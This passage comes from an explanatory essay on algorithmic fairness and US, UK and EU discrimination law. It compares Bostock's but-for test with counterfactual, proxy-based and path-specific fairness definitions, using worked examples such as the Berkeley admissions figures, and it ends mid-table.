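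Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried their method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants. The simulated bank considered only salary and account balance, but being a woman lowered both. One woman with a salary of 35,000 dollars would have earned 50,796 as a man. With groups of 50, situation testing found possible discrimination against 5 percent of the women, and their method found it against 20 percent. Changing the women to men in the model cut their rejection rate from 60.9 to 38.7 percent, close to the men's 39.2 percent. The model performed well partly because Alvarez and Ruggieri had written the equations that generated the data.

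The law-school records are a harder test. The admissions rule was again their own, with a cutoff based on the median grades and test scores at Yale. The counts given earlier for these records came from groups of 100, and the number of cases changed with the size of the groups:

| Size of each group | Race, matched comparators | Race, adjusted comparators | Sex, matched comparators | Sex, adjusted comparators |
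|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 296 | 117 | 106 |
| 50 | 61 | 337 | 229 | 253 |
| 100 | 64 | 400 | 258 | 296 |
| 200 | 75 | 476 | 368 | 449 |
| 500 | 108 | 605 | 492 | 605 |

For race, adjusted comparators found between five and eight times as many cases at every size. For sex the difference was much smaller, and with groups of 25 the matched comparators found slightly more. All the counts rise with the size of the group, probably because a larger group includes people who resemble the complainant less. (The two papers describe the threshold for a case differently. The 2023 paper counted any positive gap in rejection rates, while *Mutatis Mutandis* describes a test of statistical significance, yet the counts agree wherever the group sizes overlap.)

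Counterfactual fairness compares each applicant only with their own counterfactual, not with a group. On that basis, the rule wrongly rejected 231 non-white applicants (6.59 percent) and 56 women (0.59 percent). The group method can find more cases because an applicant and their counterfactual may both fall below the cutoff while people very similar to the counterfactual are accepted. Alvarez and Ruggieri regard this as an advantage in borderline cases, but it also means that their method can report discrimination against someone whom the rule would have rejected in the counterfactual too.

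The figure of 231 is somewhat suspect. The rule admitted 0.94 percent of non-white applicants and 2.58 percent of white applicants. Adding the 231 would raise the non-white rate to about 7.5 percent, almost three times the white rate. If the background variables were independent of race, as the model assumes, changing every applicant's race to white should make the two rates roughly equal. The rates do become roughly equal for sex, where adding the 56 women raises their rate from 1.88 to about 2.5 percent, against 2.65 percent for men. The model of race therefore seems to overcorrect for the strongest applicants, who are the only ones this cutoff affects. Race may still matter more than sex in these data, but the size of the gap depends on equations that fit those applicants poorly.

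### Adjusted scores under Title VII

A U.S. employer who adopted the ability rule would be breaking the law. One reason is *Manhart*, which held that an accurate prediction about women as a group did not justify charging individual women more for their pensions. In the example, the test understates every woman's ability by exactly 10 points, but a real employer would know only the average error. A woman whom the test had measured accurately would still get 10 extra points, and a man might lose the job to her.

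Section 703(l) is a more direct obstacle. It bars employers from adjusting test scores or cutoffs by sex, race or another protected attribute. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, explains that the ban applies even if the employer has a good business reason. He imagines a city that promotes firefighters using a written exam and a field test. The written exam predicts success well for white candidates and badly for others, and the field test does the reverse. The city may not weight the two parts differently by race, even though doing so would make its predictions more accurate.

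Congress wrote the ban to stop race-norming. In the 1980s the Department of Labor used an aptitude test to refer applicants to employers, and it ranked them only against others of the same race. According to Bent, a raw score of 300 could put a white applicant at the 45th percentile and a Black applicant at the 83rd. The Level 3 method of Kusner and colleagues is very similar, because it keeps only the difference between a person's score and the score expected for their group. A federal appeals court said in 2001 that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score would also be race-norming. That adjustment is the ability rule with race in place of sex.

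Courts have been more lenient about physical fitness. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), an appeals court accepted a requirement of thirty push-ups for men and fourteen for women, reasoning that the two standards were equally burdensome. This is a *mutatis mutandis* comparison, because it compares a woman's performance with what an equally fit man could do. But courts have justified it by physiological differences between the sexes, and an employer could not easily use that justification for a written test.

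### Whether employers may use protected attributes to correct bias

One argument for corrections is that the same feature can mean different things in different groups. Bent quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, who imagines a minority whose brightest students go into mathematics and a majority whose brightest go into finance. Software that ignores group membership will learn to favor finance students, because the majority is larger. It will overlook talented people in the minority and make worse predictions than software that uses group membership.

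Xiang describes the legal side of this as a conflict between two principles. Anti-classification forbids treating people differently on the basis of a protected attribute. Under anti-subordination, the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires paying attention to who belongs to them. She warns that if courts insist on anti-classification, they may allow biased software and forbid attempts to fix it. She also reports that fear of liability already discourages companies from measuring bias.

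Bent and Xiang both want to allow corrections, but they argue from different premises. Bent concedes that a correction based on race looks at first like disparate treatment, because someone has deliberately instructed the software to take race into account. He thinks that instruction is enough to show intent. He relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because most of the candidates in line for promotion were white and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that "the City made its employment decision because of race", however good its aims. The city could have defended itself only with strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

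Bent thinks a plaintiff with access to the software could easily prove but-for causation. An expert could remove the correction, run the program again and see whether the plaintiff now gets the job. This changes the employer's rule but not the plaintiff's race, so it can give a different answer from *Bostock*'s test. Under the ability rule, a man who scores 70 stays below the cutoff of 75 when the employer drops the correction, but he would have got the job had he been a woman with the same score. If instead he scored 76 and lost the only vacancy to a woman whose score the employer had raised from 70 to 80, both comparisons would support his claim.

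Bent defends the correction by arguing that it may qualify as voluntary affirmative action. The Supreme Court allowed some such plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), as long as they address an imbalance, do not unnecessarily harm other workers and do not become permanent. He says courts should let employers act on a disparity that their software is likely to cause, without waiting for one to appear in the workforce.

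Even a valid plan must comply with section 703(l), so Bent also argues that the section does not cover machine-learning software. The section refers to "employment related tests", whereas other parts of Title VII use the broader phrase "employment practice", and Congress was thinking of aptitude tests when it wrote the ban. In his example, an employer with a valid plan interviews white applicants whose high school average is at least 3.0 and minority applicants whose average is at least 2.75. A school average is not an employment test, so section 703(l) would not apply. This is a reasonable reading for software that works from résumés and school records. It offers little protection to software that takes a test score as an input and adjusts it by sex or race, which is hard to distinguish from Bent's firefighter example. An opponent could also argue that any system that scores applicants to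 rank them is effectively a test.

Xiang is less willing to concede that a correction is disparate treatment. She argues that a method that uses race only to cancel the effects of past discrimination could count as race-neutral, because it makes race matter less to the outcome. She reads *Ricci* narrowly because the firefighters had spent months and a good deal of money preparing for the exam, while people whose data train an algorithm have rarely made any such investment. The Court also did not object to the city's efforts to design a fair exam, including its use of racially balanced panels of assessors.

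Xiang's argument is hard to reconcile with *Bostock* when the correction changes individual scores. A man who scores 70 can say that he would have got the job as a woman with the same score, and under *Bostock* the employer's ultimate purpose is irrelevant. The employer's best answer is that the two are not similarly situated, because it cares about ability and a woman with the same score has more of it. That would be a serious argument under the general ban on discrimination in section 703(a)(1) if the employer could prove that the test was biased, but section 703(l) rules it out for employment tests. Bent and Xiang wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at two universities. That case did not concern Title VII, but it suggests that the Court would be less receptive to corrections based on race than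 either of them hoped.

Xiang has doubts of her own about counterfactual fairness. The causal graph is open to challenge, and deciding which of its paths amount to discrimination is, in her view, a legal question that courts may not want to leave to software developers. (She also describes this research as asking what would have to change in the data to produce a different decision. That fits a separate technique for explaining decisions better than it fits the definition of Kusner and colleagues.)

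In her most detailed example, which uses another correction, a company finds that its managers promoted women less often than men with the same performance reviews, qualifications and experience. It builds a model of how the managers treated men, applies that model to the women's records to estimate which of them should have been promoted, and trains its software on the corrected history. The company uses sex to repair the old data, but the finished software does not need to know anyone's sex, so it can pass the attribute-flip test. It is not necessarily counterfactually fair, because it uses each woman's actual experience, such as Maria's seven years rather than the nine she would have had as a man.

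## Proxies: decisions made without seeing the protected attribute

### The box on the application form

The employers in *Bostock* argued that an employer who never learns an applicant's sex can't be discriminating because of it (668). In their example, gay or transgender applicants tick a box on the application form, and someone else blacks out anything that would reveal an applicant's sex. The employer then rejects everyone who ticked the box.

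The U.S. Supreme Court replied by imagining a different form, with a single box for applicants who are "either black or Catholic", and an employer who hires nobody who ticks it. Gorsuch writes that the employer breaks the law even without knowing any particular applicant's race or religion, because he deliberately made hiring depend on them (668). Gorsuch then asks the reader to imagine an applicant who doesn't know the word "homosexual", and to write instructions for who should tick the box on the first form without using "man", "woman" or "sex". He thinks nobody can do it, so sex affects the decision even if only the applicant considers it (668–669).

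Alito answers that nobody can intentionally discriminate on the basis of a trait they don't know about (691). Employers have used such policies. For years the U.S. military asked applicants whether they were homosexual and refused to enlist gay people (690). At oral argument, the employees' lawyer conceded that an employer who didn't know anyone's sex would not be committing sex discrimination. Alito concludes that the same policy must also be lawful when the employer does know, just as firing a thief doesn't become sex discrimination because the employer knows the thief's sex (691). He distinguishes the form with a single box for applicants who are Black or Catholic. Anyone who ticks that box has at least one trait that Title VII protects, whereas ticking a box for homosexual applicants doesn't reveal whether the applicant is male or female (692).

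Alito is right that the two boxes differ. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. In the invented workforce of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 40 gay employees of each sex, half of those who tick the box are men, and so are half of those who don't. The tick carries no information about sex, so it isn't a proxy for sex by this definition.

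A closer analogy would be a single box to be ticked by women who support the Yankees and men who support the Red Sox. If the two groups are the same size, a tick again reveals nothing about an applicant's sex. But an employer who rejects everyone who ticks it is rejecting women for supporting the Yankees while accepting men who do. It would be strange if using one box instead of two made this lawful. Alito could reply that this employer wrote sex into his rule, whereas a rule against gay applicants does not mention it. That may be a good reply, but it no longer relies on the employer not knowing an applicant's sex. The dispute is then about what the rule contains, which is also the dispute over comparators.

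A company that deletes the sex column before training its hiring software is in much the same position as the employer with the redacted forms. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), most scholars assume that under US law this deletion is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone chose the remaining inputs to harm a group. Alito's principle supports that assumption, but Gorsuch's answer weakens it, at least when a person wrote the rule. Whether anyone intends a rule that software has learned from data is a separate question. The attribute-flip test can't help here because the software has no entry for sex to flip and so passes automatically.

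### Defined by sex, caused by sex or correlated with race

A feature can be related to a protected attribute by definition, as an effect or only by correlation. The two tests treat these relations differently:

| Feature | Relation to the attribute | Does *Bostock* reach a rule that uses it? | Does counterfactual fairness forbid its influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | Its definition refers to the person's own sex | Yes | Depends on the causal graph |
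| Career gap after childbirth | Effect of sex | Not if the rule treats all gaps alike | Yes |
| Postcode | Correlated with race | Not without more evidence | Only if a protected attribute affects where people live |

Gorsuch writes that being gay or transgender is "inextricably bound up with sex", and contrasts this with traits related to sex "in some vague sense" (660–661). Alito calls this an arbitrary line between traits that are related closely enough to sex and traits that are not (695). But Gorsuch draws the line because an employer can't discriminate against people for being gay or transgender without treating individuals differently because of their sex, not because of how closely these traits are related to sex.

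Gorsuch's challenge to write the box's instructions without mentioning sex makes that line easier to apply, but it needs a small correction. Instructions for a box marked "attended a single-sex school" would also have to mention boys or girls, yet an employer who rejected everyone from such schools, both men and women, would not obviously be discriminating by sex. Unlike with a box for homosexual applicants, people can answer that question without considering their own sex. The same is true of a box for people attracted to both men and women, which is consistent with the difficulty of applying the but-for test to a rule against bisexual employees.

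Under counterfactual fairness, the verdict on a decision based on orientation depends on whether a gay man would still have been gay had he been born female, as the graphs of Bostock's case showed.

A career gap raises the same problem as the two years of experience that Maria lost to childcare. Software that deducts points for a long gap gives her no claim of disparate treatment, because a man with the same gap loses the same points. But the software is not counterfactually fair, because she would not have had the gap if she were a man.

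The legal answer changes if the software records the reason for the gap. Title VII defines "because of sex" to include pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions, as Alito points out (695). An employer who penalized gaps for childbirth but accepted equally long gaps for other reasons would therefore be in a much weaker position. An employer who accepted gaps from new fathers but not from new mothers would be repeating the policy in *Phillips*.

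Postcodes are harder to classify because they can correlate with race for different reasons, so two cities with identical records could need different verdicts. The UK Labour Law Blog (2020) gives postcode combined with educational history as an example of a close proxy for race. If landlords turn away Black tenants, race affects where people live, so postcode is a descendant of race and counterfactual fairness forbids it from influencing the prediction. But suppose applicants live where their parents settled, and the parents' race affected that choice. An applicant's own race then has no effect on their postcode, and a counterfactually fair predictor may use it. Kusner and colleagues would prevent this by adding the parents' race to the protected attributes.

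In US law, an employer's reason for choosing a correlated feature can matter more than the strength of the correlation. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes how, when laws prohibited banks and insurers from considering race, many refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods instead. This practice, called redlining, was disparate treatment because the firms chose the neighborhoods for their racial makeup.

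They contrast it with *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), in which a worker claimed age discrimination after his employer fired him shortly before he was due to earn his pension rights. The Supreme Court held that years of service and age are distinct, even though they are correlated. It added that an employer who targeted workers by pension status because it assumed they were older would be using pension status as a proxy for age.

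### Why deleting the attribute fails

Hiding an applicant's sex works well against a manager who would discriminate on sight, but less well against a statistical model, because other inputs often contain the same information. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and each of several facts in a résumé, such as a hobby or a turn of phrase, indicates the correct sex 70 percent of the time. If these clues are independent among applicants of the same sex, a majority vote of five is right 84 percent of the time and a majority vote of twenty-one is right 97 percent of the time, even though no single clue would be an obvious proxy.

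Software can reproduce bias against women without separately guessing anyone's sex. Suppose a company has 100 men and 100 women who are equally good at their jobs, but biased managers rated every man 80 and every woman 70. Sixty of the women, and none of the men, mention a women's organization on their résumés. The company deletes sex from the data and trains software to predict the ratings. Employees who mention such an organization average 70, while the other 100 men and 40 women average about 77, so the software deducts about 7 points for the mention. The other 40 women get the same prediction as the men, so an auditor who looked only at those women would find nothing wrong.

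Amazon asked its engineers for software that could identify the best applicants from their résumés alone. *Automating Discrimination* (2022) reports that the engineers gave up after 500 attempts. The software rejected graduates of women's colleges and applicants who used the word "women's", as in "women's soccer team". *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* says the software penalized the word, which need not mean automatic rejection.

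Deleting those words would not have been enough to make the software neutral. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, draws on a Reuters report about Amazon to describe hypothetical hiring software that favors active verbs. Such software would still put women at a disadvantage if they tend to write more tentatively.

The number of attempts shows how persistent the problem was, but not how much the software's decisions depended on sex. The Broward County audit by Valério and colleagues comes closer to measuring this kind of dependence, in its case on race. When they changed defendants' race in causal models, many predictions changed too, even though none of the classifiers used race.

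Prince and Schwarcz argue that software will find proxies for a prohibited trait if the trait helps to predict the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. If the obvious proxies are removed, the software will use less obvious ones. An insurer's software that can't see genetic test results or family history might use television habits, spending or location instead. They call this virtually inevitable, which is more convincing for software with thousands of inputs than for a model with five. Prince and Schwarcz think people seldom discriminate by proxy unintentionally, and that scrutiny of obvious proxies such as zip codes usually prevents it.

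### Intervening on a proxy

Software can infer someone's sex from many facts that it may also have good reason to use, so a definition of proxy discrimination has to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) leave part of this to the designer. They define a proxy as any descendant of the protected attribute that the designer labels as one, typically because it is strongly correlated with the attribute and should not affect the prediction. Examples are names and languages spoken at home. They prefer to intervene on proxies because it is easier to say what it means to change someone's name than what it means to change their race.

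Let P be the proxy, R the prediction and Pr a probability. A predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination based on P if, for all values p and p′,

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

Here do(P = p) stands for an intervention that sets the proxy to p, so the definition covers the proxy's effects on other inputs as well as its direct effect on the prediction.

Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with a company that hires programmers, and some invented equations show how it works. Suppose the company regards an applicant's university major as a proxy for sex. Major equals 1 for computer science and 0 for anything else, and Man equals 1 for a man and 0 for a woman:

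Experience = 2 × Major + Man + U

Score = 10 × Experience

The software never sees the major. But changing someone's major to computer science gives them two more years of programming experience and 20 more points, so the software still discriminates by proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving a proxy out is enough if it affects none of the remaining inputs. Here it affects experience, so the company has to put the major back in and cancel its influence:

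Score = 10 × Experience − 20 × Major

In general, if a proxy P adds βP to a feature X, the corrected prediction is a multiple of X − βP.

Estimating β, which is 2 in this example, is difficult. Suppose men make up 80 percent of computer science majors and 40 percent of everyone else. Computer science majors then have 2.4 more years of experience on average, because the larger share of men adds 0.4 years to the difference. A company that compared the two averages would subtract 24 points instead of 20 and leave computer science majors 4 points worse off. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against this comparison when the protected attribute affects both the proxy and the feature.

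Even the correct version gives a man 10 points more than a woman with the same background variable U, so it fails counterfactual fairness. The definition of Kilbertus and colleagues permits the gap because it doesn't pass through the major. The ability rule, which adds 10 points to women's scores on a biased test, is counterfactually fair but can fail their definition. Raising someone's test score can get them hired, so the rule discriminates by proxy if the designer has labeled the score a proxy.

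The definition depends heavily on these labels. A designer who doesn't list the major will find nothing to correct. Weerts and colleagues also point out that a feature that only shares a cause with race is not a proxy under this definition, because it is not a descendant of race. A postcode could therefore predict race very accurately without being a proxy.

### Why a feature predicts

Prince and Schwarcz start from disparate impact instead of a causal graph. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly for that reason. The practice may be useful because the decision-maker wants to exclude the group or because group membership is in fact statistically linked to the outcome.

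In Prince and Schwarcz's main example, a life insurer's software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that membership is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black.

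They reach this conclusion by considering what would happen if the insurer added each attribute to its model. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model included genetic information. If the model included race instead, membership should predict claims just as well as before, assuming that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy. The same check works on the biased ratings. Once the model includes sex, mentioning a women's organization predicts nothing further, because every woman has a rating of 70. A computer science major would still predict programming experience among men, so it is not a proxy in this sense, even though Kilbertus and colleagues would let a designer treat it as one.

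This check requires knowing each person's protected attribute, which a company that blinds its data may have chosen not to collect. Prince and Schwarcz suggest the law should allow or even require companies to collect it.

Whether better data can solve the problem depends on why the attribute predicts the outcome. Suppose an employer needs tall workers but doesn't record height. Its software may use Netflix viewing habits as a proxy for sex, because sex is correlated with height. Once the employer records height, the software no longer needs the proxy. Car insurers have more difficulty replacing sex as a predictor. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to measure, although devices that track braking may help. No better measurement can replace the gene for Huntington's disease, because the gene itself causes the illness. If an insurer's software can't use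 the gene, finding a proxy for it will always improve the software's predictions.

This analysis assumes that the software predicts the right thing. In the biased-ratings example, sex predicts what managers wrote but not how well anyone worked. Kelly-Lyth raises a similar problem with software that accurately predicts who will be promoted at a company whose managers favor men. She argues that courts need not accept that accuracy as a justification.

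### Pension age at the swimming pool

British courts considered an exact proxy for sex in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). A married couple, both aged 61, went to a public swimming pool that was free for people of state pension age. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs. James swam free and Mr. James paid 75 pence. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held by three votes to two that the council had discriminated against him because of his sex, since he would have swum free but for being a man. It did not matter that the council only wanted to help people living on less money.

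Among people aged 60 to 64, pension status was an exact proxy for sex. A cashier who checked only pension cards, without knowing anyone's sex, would still have let in every woman free and charged every man. The case raises the same dispute over comparators as *Bostock*. If Mr. James's sex changes and his age stays the same, he becomes a woman of 61 and swims free, but if his pension status stays the same instead, he becomes a woman under 60 and has to pay. The majority kept his age the same, as Gorsuch did with the sex that Bostock was attracted to.

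The category matters a great deal in UK and EU law, which distinguish direct from indirect discrimination roughly as US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Direct discrimination requires no intent, and employers can almost never justify it. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that some frequently used algorithms may discriminate directly, contrary to the common view that biased algorithms are mainly a problem of indirect discrimination.

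Weerts and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, developed the argument into a two-part test. It flags software that uses a criterion inextricably linked to a protected attribute, which they call proxy capacity, and applies that criterion in a way that treats someone worse, which they call proxy use. Both parts are necessary because, for example, a photograph usually reveals skin color, but software that processes photographs might not use that information against anyone. They offer the test as a way to find warning signs, and caution that software could pass it and still discriminate directly.

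A proxy need not match the protected attribute exactly in both directions. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's highest court treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, although most women are not pregnant at any given time. Similarly, nearly all graduates of women's colleges are women, but most women did not attend one. An applicant who lost points for attending a women's college would therefore have a good argument in Britain that this was direct discrimination, even if nobody at the company knew what the software had learned.

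Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose a narrower account, in which discrimination is direct when the decision-maker treats a person adversely and regards that person's protected attribute as a reason to do so. *James* is hard to defend on this account, since the council was thinking about pensioners' incomes and apparently had nothing against men. Most learned proxies would also not count as direct discrimination, unless the people using the software saw the attribute as a reason for the adverse treatment. Alito similarly emphasized the employer's motive, while the majority in *James*, like Gorsuch, looked at how the rule treated the individual.

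Combinations of weak clues are the hardest case for either account. Twenty-one résumé details might together identify an applicant's sex 97 percent of the time, even though none of them is inextricably linked to it, and the developers may not know this. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, an article on US law, suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how much proxy power a variable may have. A cap would help with these combinations and with postcodes, but it would not have helped Gerald Bostock. Among the invented employer's 2,000 workers, knowing that someone is gay does not help predict that person's sex, so a rule against gay employees would pass under any cap.

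## Causal graphs: which paths count and what data can show

A proxy such as a postcode lies on a causal path from a protected attribute to a decision. Some researchers judge whole paths instead of single features. Path-specific fairness allows the protected attribute to influence the decision along some causal paths but not others. Its standard example is a set of admissions figures from 1973.

### The Berkeley admissions figures

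In the fall of 1973, 12,763 people applied to graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44.2 percent of the men and 34.6 percent of the women, and the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues investigated whether it was discriminating by sex. As *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) recounts, Bickel's team found that individual departments admitted men and women at rates that did not differ significantly. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups being combined.

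An invented university with two departments shows how this can happen:

| | Easier department (admits 60 percent) | Harder department (admits 20 percent) | Total admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 600 apply, 360 get in | 400 apply, 80 get in | 440 (44 percent) |
| 1,000 women | 375 apply, 225 get in | 625 apply, 125 get in | 350 (35 percent) |

Each department treats men and women alike, but the university's overall admission rate is 9 percentage points lower for women than for men. The causal graph is:

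Sex → Department → Admission, with a possible further arrow Sex → Admission

The further arrow is there only if a department's decisions depend on an applicant's sex.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) divides a gap like this into three kinds of effect. The direct effect compares men's actual chance of admission with the chance they would have if the departments saw them as women but they still applied where men apply. In the invented university both chances are 44 percent, so the direct effect is zero. The indirect effect is the change in men's chance if the departments still saw them as men but they applied where women apply. Their chance would fall from 44 to 35 percent, so the whole gap is indirect.

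These calculations imagine an applicant who is a woman when the department reads her file but who applied to the department she would have chosen as a man. No such applicant has ever existed, so we can only work out the result from a causal model.

A spurious effect is an association that arises when something else influences both the attribute and the decision. Binkyte and colleagues imagine an employer suspected of favoring conservatives. If wealth makes people more conservative and also pays for better training, conservatives will get more jobs even if the employer ignores politics. Spurious effects matter little for sex, because few things influence both a person's sex and their career. They matter more for race, because a child's race is correlated from birth with the parents' education, wealth and neighborhood.

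An average direct effect of zero can hide discrimination. Suppose the easier department admits 70 percent of women and the harder one admits only 5 percent, while men's chances stay at 60 and 20 percent. Women who applied where men apply would be admitted 44 percent of the time (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 5), the same rate as men, so the average direct effect is zero. Bhadane and colleagues therefore prefer to hold the department fixed and change only the applicant's sex, which gives +10 points in one department and −15 in the other. This is closer to *Bostock*, where the Court refused to let unfairness to Bob cancel out unfairness to Hannah.

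### Choosing which paths to permit

The invented university fails counterfactual fairness even though its departments ignore sex, because some of the women it rejected would have applied to the easier department had they been men. Kusner and colleagues discuss the Berkeley case in a supplement and offer a second definition for it, in which the designer lists the paths that count as unfair. The test then changes the protected attribute but keeps any feature that is not on a listed path at its actual value. If the designer lists only the direct path, each woman's department stays the same and the university passes.

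They justify permitting the path through department choice by treating it as the applicant's free choice. This is a moral judgment, and the facts could count against it. Women might avoid a department because its professors discourage them, or the university might create fewer places in the subjects that women prefer. Either could produce the same admissions figures and causal graph as free choice would.

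Other criteria also leave this judgment to the designer. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser's *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018) measures the average effect along the paths the designer considers unfair. Kilbertus and colleagues let the designer name "resolving variables", which the protected attribute influences in a way the designer accepts. A decision is suspect if some path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is a resolving variable, only the direct arrow from sex to admission can be a problem.

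Binkyte and colleagues accept a whole causal path if at least one variable on it is acceptable, or "explaining" in their terms. On the path Race → Neighborhood → Grades → Hiring, an employer could not defend hiring by neighborhood, but it could make the path acceptable by classifying grades as explaining. The employer would face a stricter test in a disparate impact claim, where it would have to show that the grades are job related.

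Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, describe a college that might divide the paths more finely. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect how well prepared applicants are. Opportunities also affect test scores in ways that have nothing to do with preparation, perhaps through coaching for the test. The college might accept the influence of race through preparation but not through coaching. Some invented equations show the difference, where Group equals 1 for members of a disadvantaged racial group and 0 for others:

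Opportunities = 6 − 2 × Group

Preparation = 5 × Opportunities + U

Test = Preparation + 3 × Opportunities

A member of the group whose U is 10 has opportunities of 4, preparation of 30 and a test score of 42. Outside the group, the same student would have had opportunities of 6, preparation of 40 and a score of 58. To change only the coaching path, we keep preparation at 30 and set opportunities to 6 only in the last equation, which gives a score of 30 + 18 = 48. Counterfactual fairness therefore treats the student as someone who could have scored 58, while this path-specific criterion corrects the score by only 6 points.

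A designer could permit the direct path and forbid the others. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a college that openly considers race for affirmative action while guarding against cultural bias in its tests. US employment law is closer to the reverse, since it is strictest about treating people differently because of race itself.

### Whether Bostock measures a direct effect

In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim associate direct effects with disparate treatment and the other effects with disparate impact, where business necessity can excuse some paths. This suggests that the *Bostock* test concerns the direct effect of sex, which for Maria was the 5-point deduction. Gorsuch changes the employee's sex and keeps everything else the employer cares about the same.

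This reading is better than two others in the technical literature. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that criteria limiting the effects of protected attributes, including counterfactual fairness, can be understood as codifying disparate treatment. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) cites *Bostock*'s but-for test as an example of judges using language that evokes such counterfactuals. But counterfactual fairness would also credit Maria with the two years of experience she lost to childcare, and nothing in *Bostock* requires an employer to do that.

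Under the direct-effect reading, the result depends on which variables the graph includes. Suppose managers rate every woman 10 points lower than an equally good man, and the company promotes everyone with a rating of at least 75. The graph is Sex → Rating → Promotion. An auditor who holds the rating constant finds no direct effect of sex on promotion. Yet a woman rated 70 would have been rated 80 and promoted if she were a man, and her employer caused the difference. Similarly, if the graph for Gerald Bostock's case includes sexual orientation as a step between sex and dismissal, holding orientation constant removes the direct effect and gives the comparison that the employers wanted.

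A more accurate reading would hold constant what a worker brings to the employer, such as experience, and allow changes in anything the employer derives from the worker's sex, such as a biased rating. This reading works well for the managers. It does not settle the dispute between Gorsuch and Alito over whether orientation is something a worker brings or a label the employer derives from the worker's sex and the sex of the people the worker is attracted to.

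A direct effect is also usually a difference in probabilities, whereas the but-for test concerns one actual decision. Suppose a clerk tosses a coin for each applicant. He hires every man who gets heads and every woman who gets tails, and rejects everyone else. Men and women each have a 50 percent chance of being hired, so sex has no effect on that probability. But every rejected applicant would have been hired if they had been of the other sex and the coin had landed the same way, so sex is a but-for cause of every rejection.

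The clerk also satisfies counterfactual fairness, because the definition compares probabilities. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version, which requires the same prediction with certainty in both the actual and the counterfactual case. The clerk fails that version. Kusner and colleagues preferred the original definition as more elegant and doubted that adding independent random noise to a prediction would be unfair.

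Finally, a direct effect is not always unlawful, although Binkyte and colleagues write that discrimination along the direct path can never be justified. An employee's sex directly affects which bathroom an employer assigns, and the Court in *Bostock* declined to decide whether that is discrimination.

### Hidden causes of department choice

Comparing men and women within each department shows the direct effect of sex only if nothing hidden affects both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal made this objection to Bickel soon after the Berkeley study, and gave an applicant's state of residence as an example of a hidden cause. Bhadane and colleagues give another example, technical skill, which may lead someone to choose a department and also help them get in.

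Suppose an engineering department gets applications from 500 men with strong technical skills and 500 with weak ones. It admits 60 percent of the strong men and 20 percent of the weak men, or 40 percent of the men overall. Women with weak skills are too discouraged to apply, so all the women who apply are strong, and the department admits 40 percent of them. The admission rates for men and women are equal, but a strong woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than a strong man's.

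Bhadane and colleagues worked out what the Berkeley data can show if such hidden causes may exist. They assume that nothing hidden influences both sex and either of the other variables. If sex then has no direct effect, the following must hold for every department *d*:

P(chose *d* and got in | woman) + P(chose *d* and did not get in | man) ≤ 1

The same must hold with the sexes swapped. If a department breaks either rule, sex must have a direct effect on admission. The same probabilities limit how large the effect could be in each department. In the easier department of the invented university, being a woman could lower an applicant's chance of admission by as much as 53.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 49. The range is wide even though the admission rates are equal, because we never see how the department would have treated people who applied elsewhere.

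They then applied the test to Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none broke the rules. They still conclude that Berkeley's fairness is "undecidable" from these data, because models with and without discrimination can both explain the figures.

The test would miss most discrimination. The sum for a department can't exceed the share of women who applied there plus the share of men who did. If 30 percent of each sex applied to a department, the sum could be at most 0.6, however badly the department treated women. Data on applicants' qualifications would help far more than a better test of the same figures.

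### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Even a perfect experiment would leave some questions open. Suppose half of all men score 80 on a test and half score 60, while half of all women score 70 and half score 50. Let V be a background variable that equals +10 or −10 with equal probability for everyone. Two models fit these scores:

| | Man's score | Woman's score | A woman with 70 would have scored, as a man |
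|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 + V | 60 + V | 80 |
| Model 2 | 70 − V | 60 + V | 60 |
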